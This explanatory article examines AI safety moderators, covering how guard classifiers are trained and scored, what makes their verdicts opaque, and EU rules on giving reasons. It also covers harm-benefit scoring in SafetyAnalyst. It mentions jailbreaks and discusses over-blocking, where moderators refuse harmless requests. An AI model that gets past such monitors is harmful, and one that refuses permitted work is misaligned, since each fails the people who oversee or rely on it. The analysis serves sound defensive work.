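# Interpretable and Steerable Safety Moderation for AI Systems, Compared with Opaque Content Filters

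## What a safety moderator does and the ways it can be opaque

A safety moderator is a system, separate from the AI model it monitors, that decides whether to allow a prompt, a response or an action. Developers also call it a guardrail or a guard model. Its decision on one item is the verdict, and the written rules for what a deployment allows are the policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's system, gives the two main reasons companies that offer language models have for running a moderator. The provider wants assurance that its models will not produce what its policy forbids, and some customers, such as makers of educational software, need tighter control than the provider's default.

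Many moderators are opaque filters that return only a label or a score. An opaque filter may be accurate, but a person who disputes its verdict gets no usable account of how the system reached it. Other designs aim to be interpretable, so that a person can trace a verdict through the steps that determined it, and steerable, so that the operator who deploys the moderator can change a setting and have it correctly apply a different standard without retraining the whole model. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pursues both aims by weighing predicted harms against predicted benefits. The models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) label content under whatever policy the operator supplies.

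### Where the moderator sits

A moderator can check the user's prompt before the main model answers it, the model's response before the user reads it, or both. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card for an open-weight guard (one whose trained parameters anyone can download after accepting the licence), describes the trade-off. Filtering the input catches an unsafe request immediately, but it prevents the main model from giving a safe answer to that request. An output filter allows the safe answer and intervenes only when the response is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. An output filter can also flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, according to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service.

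OpenAI's scores arrive only after the main model has finished its answer, so an application that displays the answer as the model writes it will already have shown the user anything the moderator flags. The Qwen team (2025) built Qwen3Guard to check tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) in real time.

A moderator has more to check when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts by calling tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. OpenAI's service covers the arguments that an agent passes to a tool and the text that the tool returns, but not the tool's name or description, so harmful content there goes unchecked. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* checks only for attacks on the model. It labels a string "malicious" if it looks like an attack and "benign" otherwise, and it reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a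 guard for whole agent workflows that covers 185 risk variants, from requests for cyberattacks to hazardous actions by the agent itself. The guard's fast mode returns only a classification, in 45 to 57 milliseconds, while its slower mode first writes a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model produces before its answer, for auditors and human reviewers.

After the moderator gives its verdict, the operator chooses whether to block the item, let it through but flag it for a human reviewer, or reroute it. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the system passes the request to another model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.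 Depending on the deployment, a false alarm may therefore leave the user with no answer, an answer from a different model, or no noticeable change.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines moderation as a function that returns 1 for content that is harmful under a target policy and 0 for everything else. The developer of a fixed-taxonomy classifier builds that policy in during training. The classifier learns to recognise a list of harm categories, called the taxonomy, from examples that people have labelled.

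Markov and colleagues describe the process at OpenAI in unusual detail. They began with five top-level categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided some of them by severity, so that a call to kill members of a group is classed as more serious than an insult to them. The classifier predicts eight categories. They had to make some arbitrary choices about where to draw the lines. For example, the taxonomy counts "I will kill you" as violence, although they concede that it may be unobjectionable in fiction.

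Next the team needed examples, but harmful ones are rare in real traffic. They took random samples of production data, masked personal information, and ran the current classifier on the samples. They then chose some items for human labelling at random, some because the classifier scored them as probably harmful, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This selection method, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling would have. For categories that still had too few examples, the team used GPT-3 to generate synthetic ones.

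A classifier learns the errors in its training labels. To find these errors, the team trained one model on each half of the data, used each to score the other half, and audited a sample of the items where prediction and label disagreed. If more than 30% of that sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the disputed items. The mix of training examples caused other errors. An early version classified the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team added examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", in which the subject was sometimes a demographic group and sometimes an object like a black blanket, so that the classifier would no longer treat a group's name as sufficient evidence of hate.

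Training labels can come from other models as well as from people. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Meta did something similar for *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, using the large Llama 3.1 405B model to label some of the training examples.

After training, the classifier gives each new item a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The system flags an item if its score reaches a set threshold and passes it otherwise. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the service flags a frame from a war film for "violence", where it scores 0.86, but not for "graphic violence", where it scores 0.38. An operator who wants stricter treatment of gore can ignore the built-in flag and act on any graphic-violence score above, say, 0.3. This gives the operator some control, but only over how much evidence of graphic violence to require, not over what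 the classifier counts as graphic violence.

OpenAI's service now has 13 categories and accepts text and images, but only six of the categories apply to images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the service still used the model from September 2024. Developers can request that dated version or a "latest" label. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model, and that a policy tuned to particular scores may then need recalibration.

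Meta's Llama Guard 4 is itself a language model, with 12 billion parameters. Meta made it by cutting down its general-purpose Llama 4 Scout and fine-tuning the result on labelled examples. It outputs the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Of the 14 categories, 13 come from the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The model doesn't output a score, but an operator who runs it can derive one from the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe". Mistral's Shieldstral guard gets its score in a similar way from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

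The family's taxonomy is also only partly fixed. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that the list of categories is sent as ordinary text with every item, and developers can rewrite the descriptions to suit their own use. But Meta trained the model on its own 14 categories, so editing a description does not guarantee that the model will apply a different standard.

In August 2026, Llama Guard 4 was still the newest Llama Guard in Meta's documentation, and NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* page still described a hosted trial of it. But according to its *Model Deprecation* page, the cloud provider Groq shut the model off on 5 March 2026 and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard-20b instead because customers could supply their own policy.

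### Counting the errors

Suppose a service handles a million messages, 0.1% of which are harmful, and its moderator catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Allowed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the moderator flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.15 here on a scale from 0 to 1.

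Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reveal this problem. This moderator is right 99% of the time, but one that allowed every message would be right 99.9% of the time. Markov and colleagues had the same difficulty when they audited their annotators, whose agreement with the auditors could look arbitrarily high because nearly everything was harmless. A single category of harm can also be rarer than the assumed 0.1%. Among sampled user prompts at OpenAI, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At the rate for hateful threats, the moderator in the example would raise roughly 10,000 false alarms to catch 153 threats.

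Whether 9,990 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to flagged messages. A team of reviewers might work through a queue of 10,890. If every flag is a block, the service blocks 9,990 messages that broke no rule, which researchers call over-blocking. For half of its alarms to be true at the same recall, the moderator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, less than a tenth of its current rate. The operator can lower the rate by raising the threshold, but recall falls as well. For this reason, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) argues for judging a guard by its recall at a small false-positive rate that the operator has fixed as acceptable. This measure penalises guards whose scores bunch up near 0 and 1, because adjusting the threshold then gives little control over the false-positive rate.

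F1 also depends heavily on the test set. The same moderator's F1 rises from 0.15 to 0.94 when it is tested on a million messages of which half are harmful. SORRY-Bench, the largest public benchmark Li and colleagues used to compare moderators, consists of unsafe prompts. A moderator cannot raise a false alarm on it, so F1 there reflects only recall and doesn't measure over-blocking.

Test sets also follow their own policies. OpenAI's service averaged an F1 of 41.1% in that comparison, against 64.6% for Llama Guard 3. Part of the gap arises because Li and colleagues tested whether a prompt would be unsafe to answer, while OpenAI's categories mostly concern what the text itself contains. Meta declined to publish comparisons with competitors for a similar reason, since other guards follow different policies. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 reached 69% recall, an 11% false-positive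 rate and an F1 of 61% when filtering outputs. The Decoder reports that it scored 69.1% in Mistral's tests, while Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both scored 84.9%. Mistral was testing its own product, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Llama Guard 4 has fallen behind.

A single average can also hide weak categories. OpenAI reports each category's area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. It is 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. An operator who uses the service mainly to catch threats therefore gets much worse performance than one who uses it to catch sexual content.

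### Four things that people call opaque

None of these numbers shows why a moderator reached an individual verdict. Critics who call a moderator a black box may mean any of four problems, and fixing one can leave the others unsolved.

The policy may be secret. Users then cannot know in advance what the service forbids, and an outside auditor cannot tell a mistake from the correct application of a rule the auditor would have rejected.

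A moderator may be opaque because people cannot follow its computation. Li and colleagues complain that there is no straightforward way to determine why a prompt was judged harmful by a classifier that learns a direct link between text and label. Publishing the parameters does not help much, because a person cannot read billions of numbers as a series of steps.

Sometimes a moderator gives no reason for its verdict, which is a separate fault from being hard to follow. A list of banned words is easy to follow, but a service that uses one may tell the user only "blocked". A language model can write a fluent rationale (the text that a moderator offers as its reasons) even though the computation behind its verdict is still hard to follow.

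Finally, the intervention may be hidden from users. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 when it has rerouted a request to Opus 4.8. If it didn't, they would think Opus 4.8's answer came from Fable 5 and wouldn't know to object to the rerouting.

Llama Guard 4 is about as open as a classifier of its size can be in two of these respects. Meta publishes a description of every category, and anyone with a suitable graphics processor can run the model on their own messages and count its errors. But the only reason the model gives for a decision is a category code. In Meta's example, it answers the question "how do I make a bomb?" with "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. That category covers nerve gas, atomic weapons and cluster munitions, and a reader might equally have expected S1, violent crimes, which includes terrorism. The output doesn't explain why the model chose S9, and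 a person can't work out the reason by reading its 12 billion downloadable parameters.

OpenAI does not release its moderation model's parameters, so outsiders can study the model only by sending it items and recording the results. OpenAI does publish the service's rules, its accuracy by category and an outline of its training data. The service also returns 13 scores, where Llama Guard returns a word and a code. The scores let the operator see near misses, such as the war film's 0.38 for graphic violence, that a label alone would hide. However, they don't explain why an item was scored as it was, and the published rules define each category in only a sentence or two. The labelling instructions that Markov and colleagues describe, by contrast, grew over repeated sessions to include numerous examples of borderline cases. The classifier learned how to treat such cases from annotators using instructions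 of that kind, so a developer who reads only the short definition will sometimes guess wrong about them.

Both products return their results to the operator's application, which controls what, if anything, the user learns about the intervention. A company could build on Llama Guard 4, which has public categories and downloadable parameters, and still delete every message the model marks unsafe without telling the user.

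## What counts as an explanation of a verdict, and whom it serves

The category code that Llama Guard 4 returns with an "unsafe" verdict is a limited explanation. A user who wants to appeal, a reviewer with a long queue, the policy's author and an outside auditor would each want something different beyond the code.

### Four forms of explanation

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) uses the post "immigrants are parasites" as an example of hate speech. A moderator that flags this post could explain its verdict in at least four ways.

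An explanation could cite the rule that the post breaks, such as a ban on comparing people to insects because of their ethnic origin. The wording is the same for every post that breaks the rule, so any classifier that predicts a category can supply it with almost no extra work. Llama Guard's codes are the shortest form of such a citation.

A moderation system could explain its verdict by highlighting the offending words. In a post that says immigrants are parasites, a simple highlight would mark only "parasites". Calabrese and colleagues also tag each marked phrase with its role under the policy. They tag "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Highlights work less well when a post implies an insult, because there may be no specific words to mark.

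A moderation system could explain its verdict with a free-text rationale, which can spell out an implied insult or take context into account. But as Calabrese and colleagues point out, the rationale may not identify the target, the intent or the abusive words. It may also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what determined the verdict. Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the reasons and checking whether the verdict changes.

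Finally, an explanation could show the intermediate results from which the system computes its verdict, so that a person can trace how it got there. The moderator that Li and colleagues built lists the harms and benefits that might follow from a request, labels each one for likelihood, severity and immediacy, and combines them into a score using 28 weights. A person who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate the score. They can't do that with a citation, a highlight or a rationale that a developer attaches after a classifier has reached its verdict.

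### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that only traceable explanations are good enough when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to building a black box and then explaining it with a second model that replicates most of its behaviour. She says developers should instead build models that people can follow. Some of her five premises apply to language better than others.

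Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such models elsewhere. Many different models can often come close to the best accuracy on a finite dataset, and a large set of good models probably includes one that people can understand.

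However, she makes this claim mainly for structured data with "naturally meaningful features", such as a table in which a person's age means the same thing in every row. Raw text doesn't meet this condition, because a word like "kill" means different things in a threat, a crime novel and a question about closing a computer program. A short list of rules about words would therefore misjudge many messages.

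One solution is the kind of neural network Rudin proposes for images, which, like text, lack ready-made features. It compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. For example, it might classify a bird by how closely its head and throat resemble those of a typical sparrow, using a weighted combination of these similarities to reach its verdict. These networks have been about as accurate as the black-box models they were derived from. A text moderator built the same way could show the labelled messages most similar to the new one, although people would still have to trust the network's learned measure of similarity.

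The other way is to have a language model produce the meaningful features, as Li and colleagues do with their lists of harms and benefits. They report an average F1 of 0.81, against less than 0.72 for existing moderators. The systems also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the structure, but it does show that a system with a traceable final step can be competitively accurate. The earlier step is still opaque, so a person can trace how "severe" and "likely" raised the score, but not why the language model judged the harm to be severe and likely.

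Rudin next argues that explanations of a black box cannot be completely faithful. An explanation that matched everything the model computed would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs correctly while relying on features the model doesn't use. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history alone. Because race correlates with both, a second model could use race to reproduce those predictions and wrongly attribute them to race.

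This premise needs some adjustment for language models, which can write their own rationales without a second model. The danger is much the same, though, because the rationale need not match the computation that produced the verdict. A language model with the flaw of OpenAI's early classifier might flag a harmless message because it names a group, then write that the message's tone is hostile.

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin's example is a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. For one photograph, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for the label "flute". The maps showed which parts of the image mattered but not how the network used them. Highlighted words have the same limitation, since a highlight on "kill" looks the same whether the moderator took the sentence as a threat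 or as an instruction to a computer. Tags like those Calabrese and colleagues use reduce the problem by labeling each phrase with its role.

Rudin's fourth concern is that people often need to combine a score with information the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it properly. This is less of a problem for language moderators, because an operator can often add the missing context as text. But a reviewer who knows that the user is a novelist and sees only a violence score of 0.86 still can't tell how much to discount the score.

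The last premise is that complicated systems make human error more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry surveys will contain at least one mistake. This matters little for moderation, where the message itself is the input. Rudin's related point about troubleshooting does apply, because a team that adds an explanation model to a black box has two models to debug.

Rudin's argument is about high-stakes decisions, but the stakes in moderation vary widely. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) classes online advertising and handwriting recognition as low-stakes, and a chatbot's refusal to write a violent joke surely belongs with them. Closing someone's account, withholding urgent medical information and missing a credible threat have higher stakes. For routine refusals, the better reason to want an interpretable moderator is troubleshooting, which Rudin names as the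 other main use of interpretable models.

### The blocked user

A blocked user needs to know what the moderator flagged, which rule it applied and how to appeal. The explanation succeeds if a user who broke the rule can avoid breaking it again, and a user who did not can say what the moderator got wrong.

Reddit is a natural place to study this because users whose posts are removed only sometimes learn why. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) sampled 32 million posts and characterised the explanations for removals using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. They then linked the explanations to users' later behaviour, including whether they posted again and whether moderators removed those posts too. The explanations often taught users the community's norms, and the researchers concluded that educating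 users can improve community outcomes more than punishing them. In a companion study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) found that users who received an explanation or had read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

These associations may partly reflect who gets an explanation, since moderators don't explain removals at random. People who read guidelines may also have already been more committed to the community. *Who, Why, and How*, which covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, notes that earlier research mostly treated moderation as a uniform intervention, although its effects may depend on who moderates, what the violation was and how the moderator words the message.

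The findings also apply only partly to AI assistants. Someone in a private chat has no community norms to learn, and a user who tries again after a refusal may be correcting an honest mistake or looking for a way around the rule. Perceived fairness is also a poor measure of success on its own, because explanations that led people to accept mistaken refusals would score well.

### The human reviewer

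A reviewer already has the authority to decide and mostly needs to decide quickly. An explanation succeeds for the reviewer if it saves time without reducing accuracy, particularly on items where the moderator is wrong.

Calabrese and colleagues tested this with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting they saw only the post, in another they also saw the text of the rule it supposedly broke, and in the third they saw the post with tagged highlights. The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the blocks of posts between them.

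To imitate an imperfect system, they included 10% harmless posts that the system wrongly reported, and another 10% that broke the policy but had wrong explanations. The remaining 80% were hateful posts with correct explanations.

| | Rule text | Tagged highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Reviewers significantly faster | 5 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
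| Reviewers significantly slower | 7 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Reviewers who used it consistently | 8% | 60% |

Reviewers took about 18 seconds per post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. For the queue of 10,890 flagged messages in the earlier example, that would be about four hours out of 55. The three reviewers whom the tags slowed down had all seen that setting first and may still have been getting used to posts unlike those they normally review. The rule text probably made no difference because experienced reviewers already know the rules. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule text only when in doubt, and another 12% had ignored it.

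Accuracy did not change significantly in either setting, even for harmless posts and posts with wrong explanations, so reviewers showed no clear sign of deferring to the system when it was wrong. But a small effect is still possible, and the study tested short tags rather than fluent paragraphs. Crowdworkers may be more suggestible than these reviewers. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. They add that people without professional training often change such judgements over time even without new information, so the explanations may not have caused all of those changes.

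The time saving also depends on accurate explanations. The researchers used tags from a human-annotated dataset and edited them by hand, because the best available model for producing such tags had an F1 of only about 53%. They feared that reviewers would start to ignore a system that made obvious mistakes. Language models have improved greatly since then, but operators who want the same saving should check that their moderator's highlights are about as accurate as the study's.

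### The policy author

The policy author cares more about patterns across many verdicts than about any single one. If a moderator blocks too many medical questions, the author needs to know which rule or setting causes this and which other verdicts would change if they edited it. The explanation succeeds if the author's edit fixes those errors without changing correct verdicts.

Citations help a policy author find the rule that needs revising, because the author can count them. If most of the wrongly blocked medical questions fall under a rule about self-harm, that rule is the obvious one to rewrite. A traceable structure can narrow the search further. In Li and colleagues' system, a policy author could see whether the language model had predicted an unlikely harm, or had correctly predicted a minor harm that was then counted too heavily. The weights need changing only in the second case.

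Rudin describes a similar benefit from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. She also describes a medical network that responded to the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the equipment used rather than the patient's condition.

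Rationales are riskier for the policy author than for anyone else. A reviewer who receives an unfaithful rationale can still look at the post and decide correctly, but an author who trusts a thousand of them may spend a week rewriting a rule that had nothing to do with the errors.

### The outside auditor

An outside auditor, such as a regulator or an academic, wants to know whether a moderator works as its operator claims. To find out, the auditor needs many verdicts, the content they apply to, and a sample of what the moderator let through. The audit succeeds if the auditor can independently estimate error rates and determine whether the errors disproportionately affect particular groups or viewpoints.

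The European Union has gone furthest in supplying the reasons for moderation decisions. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to send every statement of reasons to a public database, with personal data removed. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call this "automated transparency". *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms to study how the platforms used automation and in which countries they applied their decisions.

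But the database leaves out the content that the platforms moderated, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An auditor can count how often a platform cited its rule on hate speech, but cannot check whether any of those posts were hateful. The Commission directs researchers who need the content to a separate data-request procedure under Article 40 of the Act. The statements also cover only restrictions, so they contain no evidence about harmful posts that a platform missed.

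### The duty to give reasons in EU law

Providers write the statements in the database to comply with Article 17 of the DSA, which applies to hosting services, meaning services that store information provided by users at their request. A provider must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts the visibility of a user's content, or the user's payments, access to the service or account, because it considers the content illegal or in breach of its terms.

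*Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) sets out what the statement must contain. The provider must specify the restriction, the facts and circumstances it relied on, and the ways to seek redress. It must cite the law or contractual term and explain why the content is incompatible with it. Where relevant, it must also give the restriction's duration and geographical scope, and any use of automated means. The provider must disclose the identity of the person who reported the content if this is strictly necessary.

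The statement must be precise enough for the user to appeal effectively, but an automated system may issue it. There are exceptions for deceptive high-volume commercial content (such as spam), certain orders from public authorities, and users whose electronic contact details the provider doesn't have.

None of this requires an interpretable moderator. A provider with a completely opaque classifier could meet most of the requirements with a citation, a highlight and a sentence linking the two. The requirement to state the facts "relied on" is harder to meet, since a provider may not know which features of a message its classifier relied on. Rudin sees the same weakness in the "right to an explanation" under EU data protection law, which leaves unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

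Whether Article 17 applies to AI assistants is unsettled. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom chatbots they build, known as GPTs. They also classify search engines as hosting services, but acknowledge that scholars have no consensus on this.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks that the service poses to minors and to fundamental rights. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation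 Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on the search function and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. So the decision doesn't settle whether OpenAI owes users a statement of reasons when ChatGPT refuses a request.

Whether Article 17 applies may depend on what the moderator blocks. The article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Statement of reasons*, refers to "information provided by the recipient of the service". If ChatGPT is a hosting service, these words easily cover a custom GPT that OpenAI takes down, or an account that it closes because of what the user uploaded. They fit a blocked response poorly, because the model produced it. The user does provide a blocked prompt, but nobody else was going to see it, so it is doubtful that blocking it restricts its visibility. A lawyer might argue instead that the refusal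 suspends part of the service because of the prompt's content.

OpenAI already reports some of its moderation under the Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT's chat interface and search function, and says users can challenge certain decisions through an internal complaints process. The letter counts warnings to users as suspensions of the service. It doesn't mention Article 17, so it doesn't indicate whether OpenAI thinks a refusal in a chat requires a statement of reasons.

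### When a persuasive rationale supports a wrong verdict

One objection to giving reasons is that a persuasive rationale can make a wrong verdict harder to contest. Suppose a moderator blocks a nurse's question about the toxic dose of a common painkiller and writes that the question "seeks a method of self-harm". The nurse may assume that the system detected something in the wording and give up. If the nurse appeals, a reviewer who reads the rationale first may interpret the question the same way. If the moderator actually reacted to the name of the drug, the rationale is unfaithful, and the nurse will have to rebut a reason that played no part in the verdict.

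The objection is a good argument against relying on free text alone but a weaker one for giving no reasons, because a nurse who sees only the word "blocked" has nothing to rebut. A citation of the rule and a highlight of the relevant words would serve the nurse better than a paragraph of explanation. Anyone can compare the rule on self-harm with the highlighted words and see that a question about a toxic dose doesn't express an intention to take one. The comparison is useful even if the highlight is unfaithful to how the classifier decided, because the appeal is only about whether the message broke the rule. The operator can also keep the moderator's rationale from swaying the reviewer by having the reviewer record a judgement before reading it.

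An appeal also requires the original content. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about social media decisions, received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, more than 12,000 of them within its remit. It also reports that in an earlier set of 50 decisions on disputes from Ireland, users won the vast majority by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Without the content, the centre could not have judged the platforms' reasons, however well they were written.

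Users often win when someone reviews a moderation decision. Platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions since the DSA took effect, according to Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Services Act Enters Enforcement Phase and New Compliance Pressures Emerge*, although that figure doesn't measure how much the stated reasons helped. For an AI assistant, a comparable right of appeal would require the operator to keep the blocked prompt and any withheld response until the appeal deadline passed. Some users would prefer to have both deleted, so the operator could offer them that choice when it notifies them of the block.

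## Scoring harms and benefits with adjustable weights

Disputing a moderator's reasons can change its verdict only if those reasons determined the verdict. SafetyAnalyst, a system that Li and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, is designed to guarantee that they do. A language model lists the possible harms and benefits of answering a prompt, and a separate calculation with 28 adjustable weights then turns the list into a verdict without using the prompt again.

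### From a prompt to a list of effects

SafetyAnalyst evaluates prompts, not responses. It assumes that the AI system complied and gave a helpful answer with specific details or step-by-step guidance, so it doesn't account for safer answers the system might have given.

On that assumption, the language model lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the answer might affect. For the question "What instigated the Rwandan genocide of 1994?" they include the user, the AI system's developers, survivors and their families, and historians. For each stakeholder, the model lists actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. For example, explaining the genocide's causes would benefit the user by giving them accurate information but might also upset them.

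Each effect gets a label for likelihood, extent and immediacy. Likelihood is low (under 30%), medium, or high (over 70%). Extent has four levels, which for harms are "minor" (isolated and reversible), "significant", "substantial" and "major" (systemic and irreversible). Immediacy is whether the effect would happen at once or later. In the genocide example, the model labels the gain in accurate information as highly likely, significant and immediate, and lasting emotional harm to the user as unlikely, significant and delayed.

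SafetyAnalyst sorts harmful actions into 16 categories, such as deception and self-harm, from AIR 2024, a taxonomy that draws on government and company policies. Li and colleagues found no formal taxonomy of effects in the AI safety literature, so they wrote one based on the work of the moral philosophers Bernard Gert and John Rawls. It has 15 types of harm, including death and damage to ecosystems, and 15 corresponding benefits. A filter with a conventional taxonomy might flag a question about taking drugs through airport security because smuggling is a crime. SafetyAnalyst would also record what could happen next, such as the user's arrest.

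Many language models can write these lists, but the process is slow and expensive. With GPT-4o, it takes 2,981 queries and costs $3.20, apparently for a single prompt. Li and colleagues therefore used distillation. They had five large models produce 18.5 million features (stakeholders, actions, effects and their labels) for about 19,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the results. HarmReporter lists harms and BenefitReporter lists benefits. Each needs a single query.

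Despite these numbers, the training data has limited variety. About 93% of the examples came from WildJailbreak, a dataset of synthetic prompts, and 6% came from real conversations with chatbots. One teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote 72% of the lists. To prepare the students for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, the team also paired each of 6,368 disguised requests with the list for its plain version.

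### From the list to a score

For each effect, the calculation multiplies four numbers, and it then adds up the results:

H = Σ w(action) × f(likelihood) × g(extent) × h(immediacy)

The sum covers every effect of every action on every stakeholder, and a higher H means a more harmful prompt. For a harm, w is the weight of the action's category, between 0 and 1. The other three factors equal 1 if the harm is highly likely, major and immediate, and can be smaller otherwise, so a single harm never adds more than 1. Benefits are negative, and a further factor shrinks them relative to harms. Sixteen of the 28 weights are for categories of harmful action, and the others determine how much the labels matter and how much benefits count.

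Li and colleagues fitted the weights on 500 prompts from WildJailbreak, which labels each prompt harmful or benign. A logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−H), converts a prompt's score, H, into a probability that the prompt is harmful. Maximum-likelihood estimation then finds the weights that make the known labels most probable. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and the system classifies any prompt that scores above 0 as unsafe.

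In the published fit, a beneficial effect counts 7.59% as much as a comparable harmful one. Suppose a user asks how locksmiths open a front door without a key. HarmReporter lists one harm, a burglary, which adds 0.8. BenefitReporter lists five benefits, such as a locked-out tenant getting home, and gives them all the highest labels, so each subtracts 0.0759. The score is 0.8 − 5 × 0.0759 = +0.42, which corresponds to a probability of 60%, and the system flags the prompt.

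An operator who finds this too strict could raise the benefit factor to 0.2. The score would then be 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 45%, and the same prompt would pass. The verdict flips at a factor of 0.16. At the fitted value, it would take 11 such benefits to outweigh the burglary.

### Why benefits count for so little

The 7.59% reflects how little benefits help to separate harmful prompts from benign ones in WildJailbreak, which is what the weights were fitted to do. It is not a moral judgement that avoiding a harm matters 13 times as much as providing a benefit. Multiplying the average counts that Li and colleagues report gives roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and 90 for a benign one. The corresponding numbers of beneficial effects are about 205 and 185.

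An ablation supports this explanation. Li and colleagues randomly shuffled one kind of feature at a time across prompts and measured the effect on F1. They used WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, a test set with both plain prompts and adversarial prompts that disguise the request.

| What they shuffled | WildGuardTest, plain | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
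| Harms | 78.6 | 71.1 | 76.6 |
| Benefits | 89.9 | 79.6 | 88.5 |
| Likelihood | 82.0 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Action | 88.6 | 78.8 | 87.4 |
| Extent | 90.7 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Immediacy | 90.5 | 80.5 | 89.3 |

Shuffling the benefits never lowers performance by more than one point, and shuffling extent or immediacy sometimes improves it slightly. So the verdict depends mostly on how many likely harms the language model lists. Even the categories of action, whose weights an operator would probably adjust first, contribute at most 2.3 points.

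That makes SafetyAnalyst less of a cost-benefit analysis than its design implies, at least on these datasets. Li and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold where annotators are likely to disagree, so they kept the full list. Benefits could well matter more for a borderline prompt, where a few points can change the verdict.

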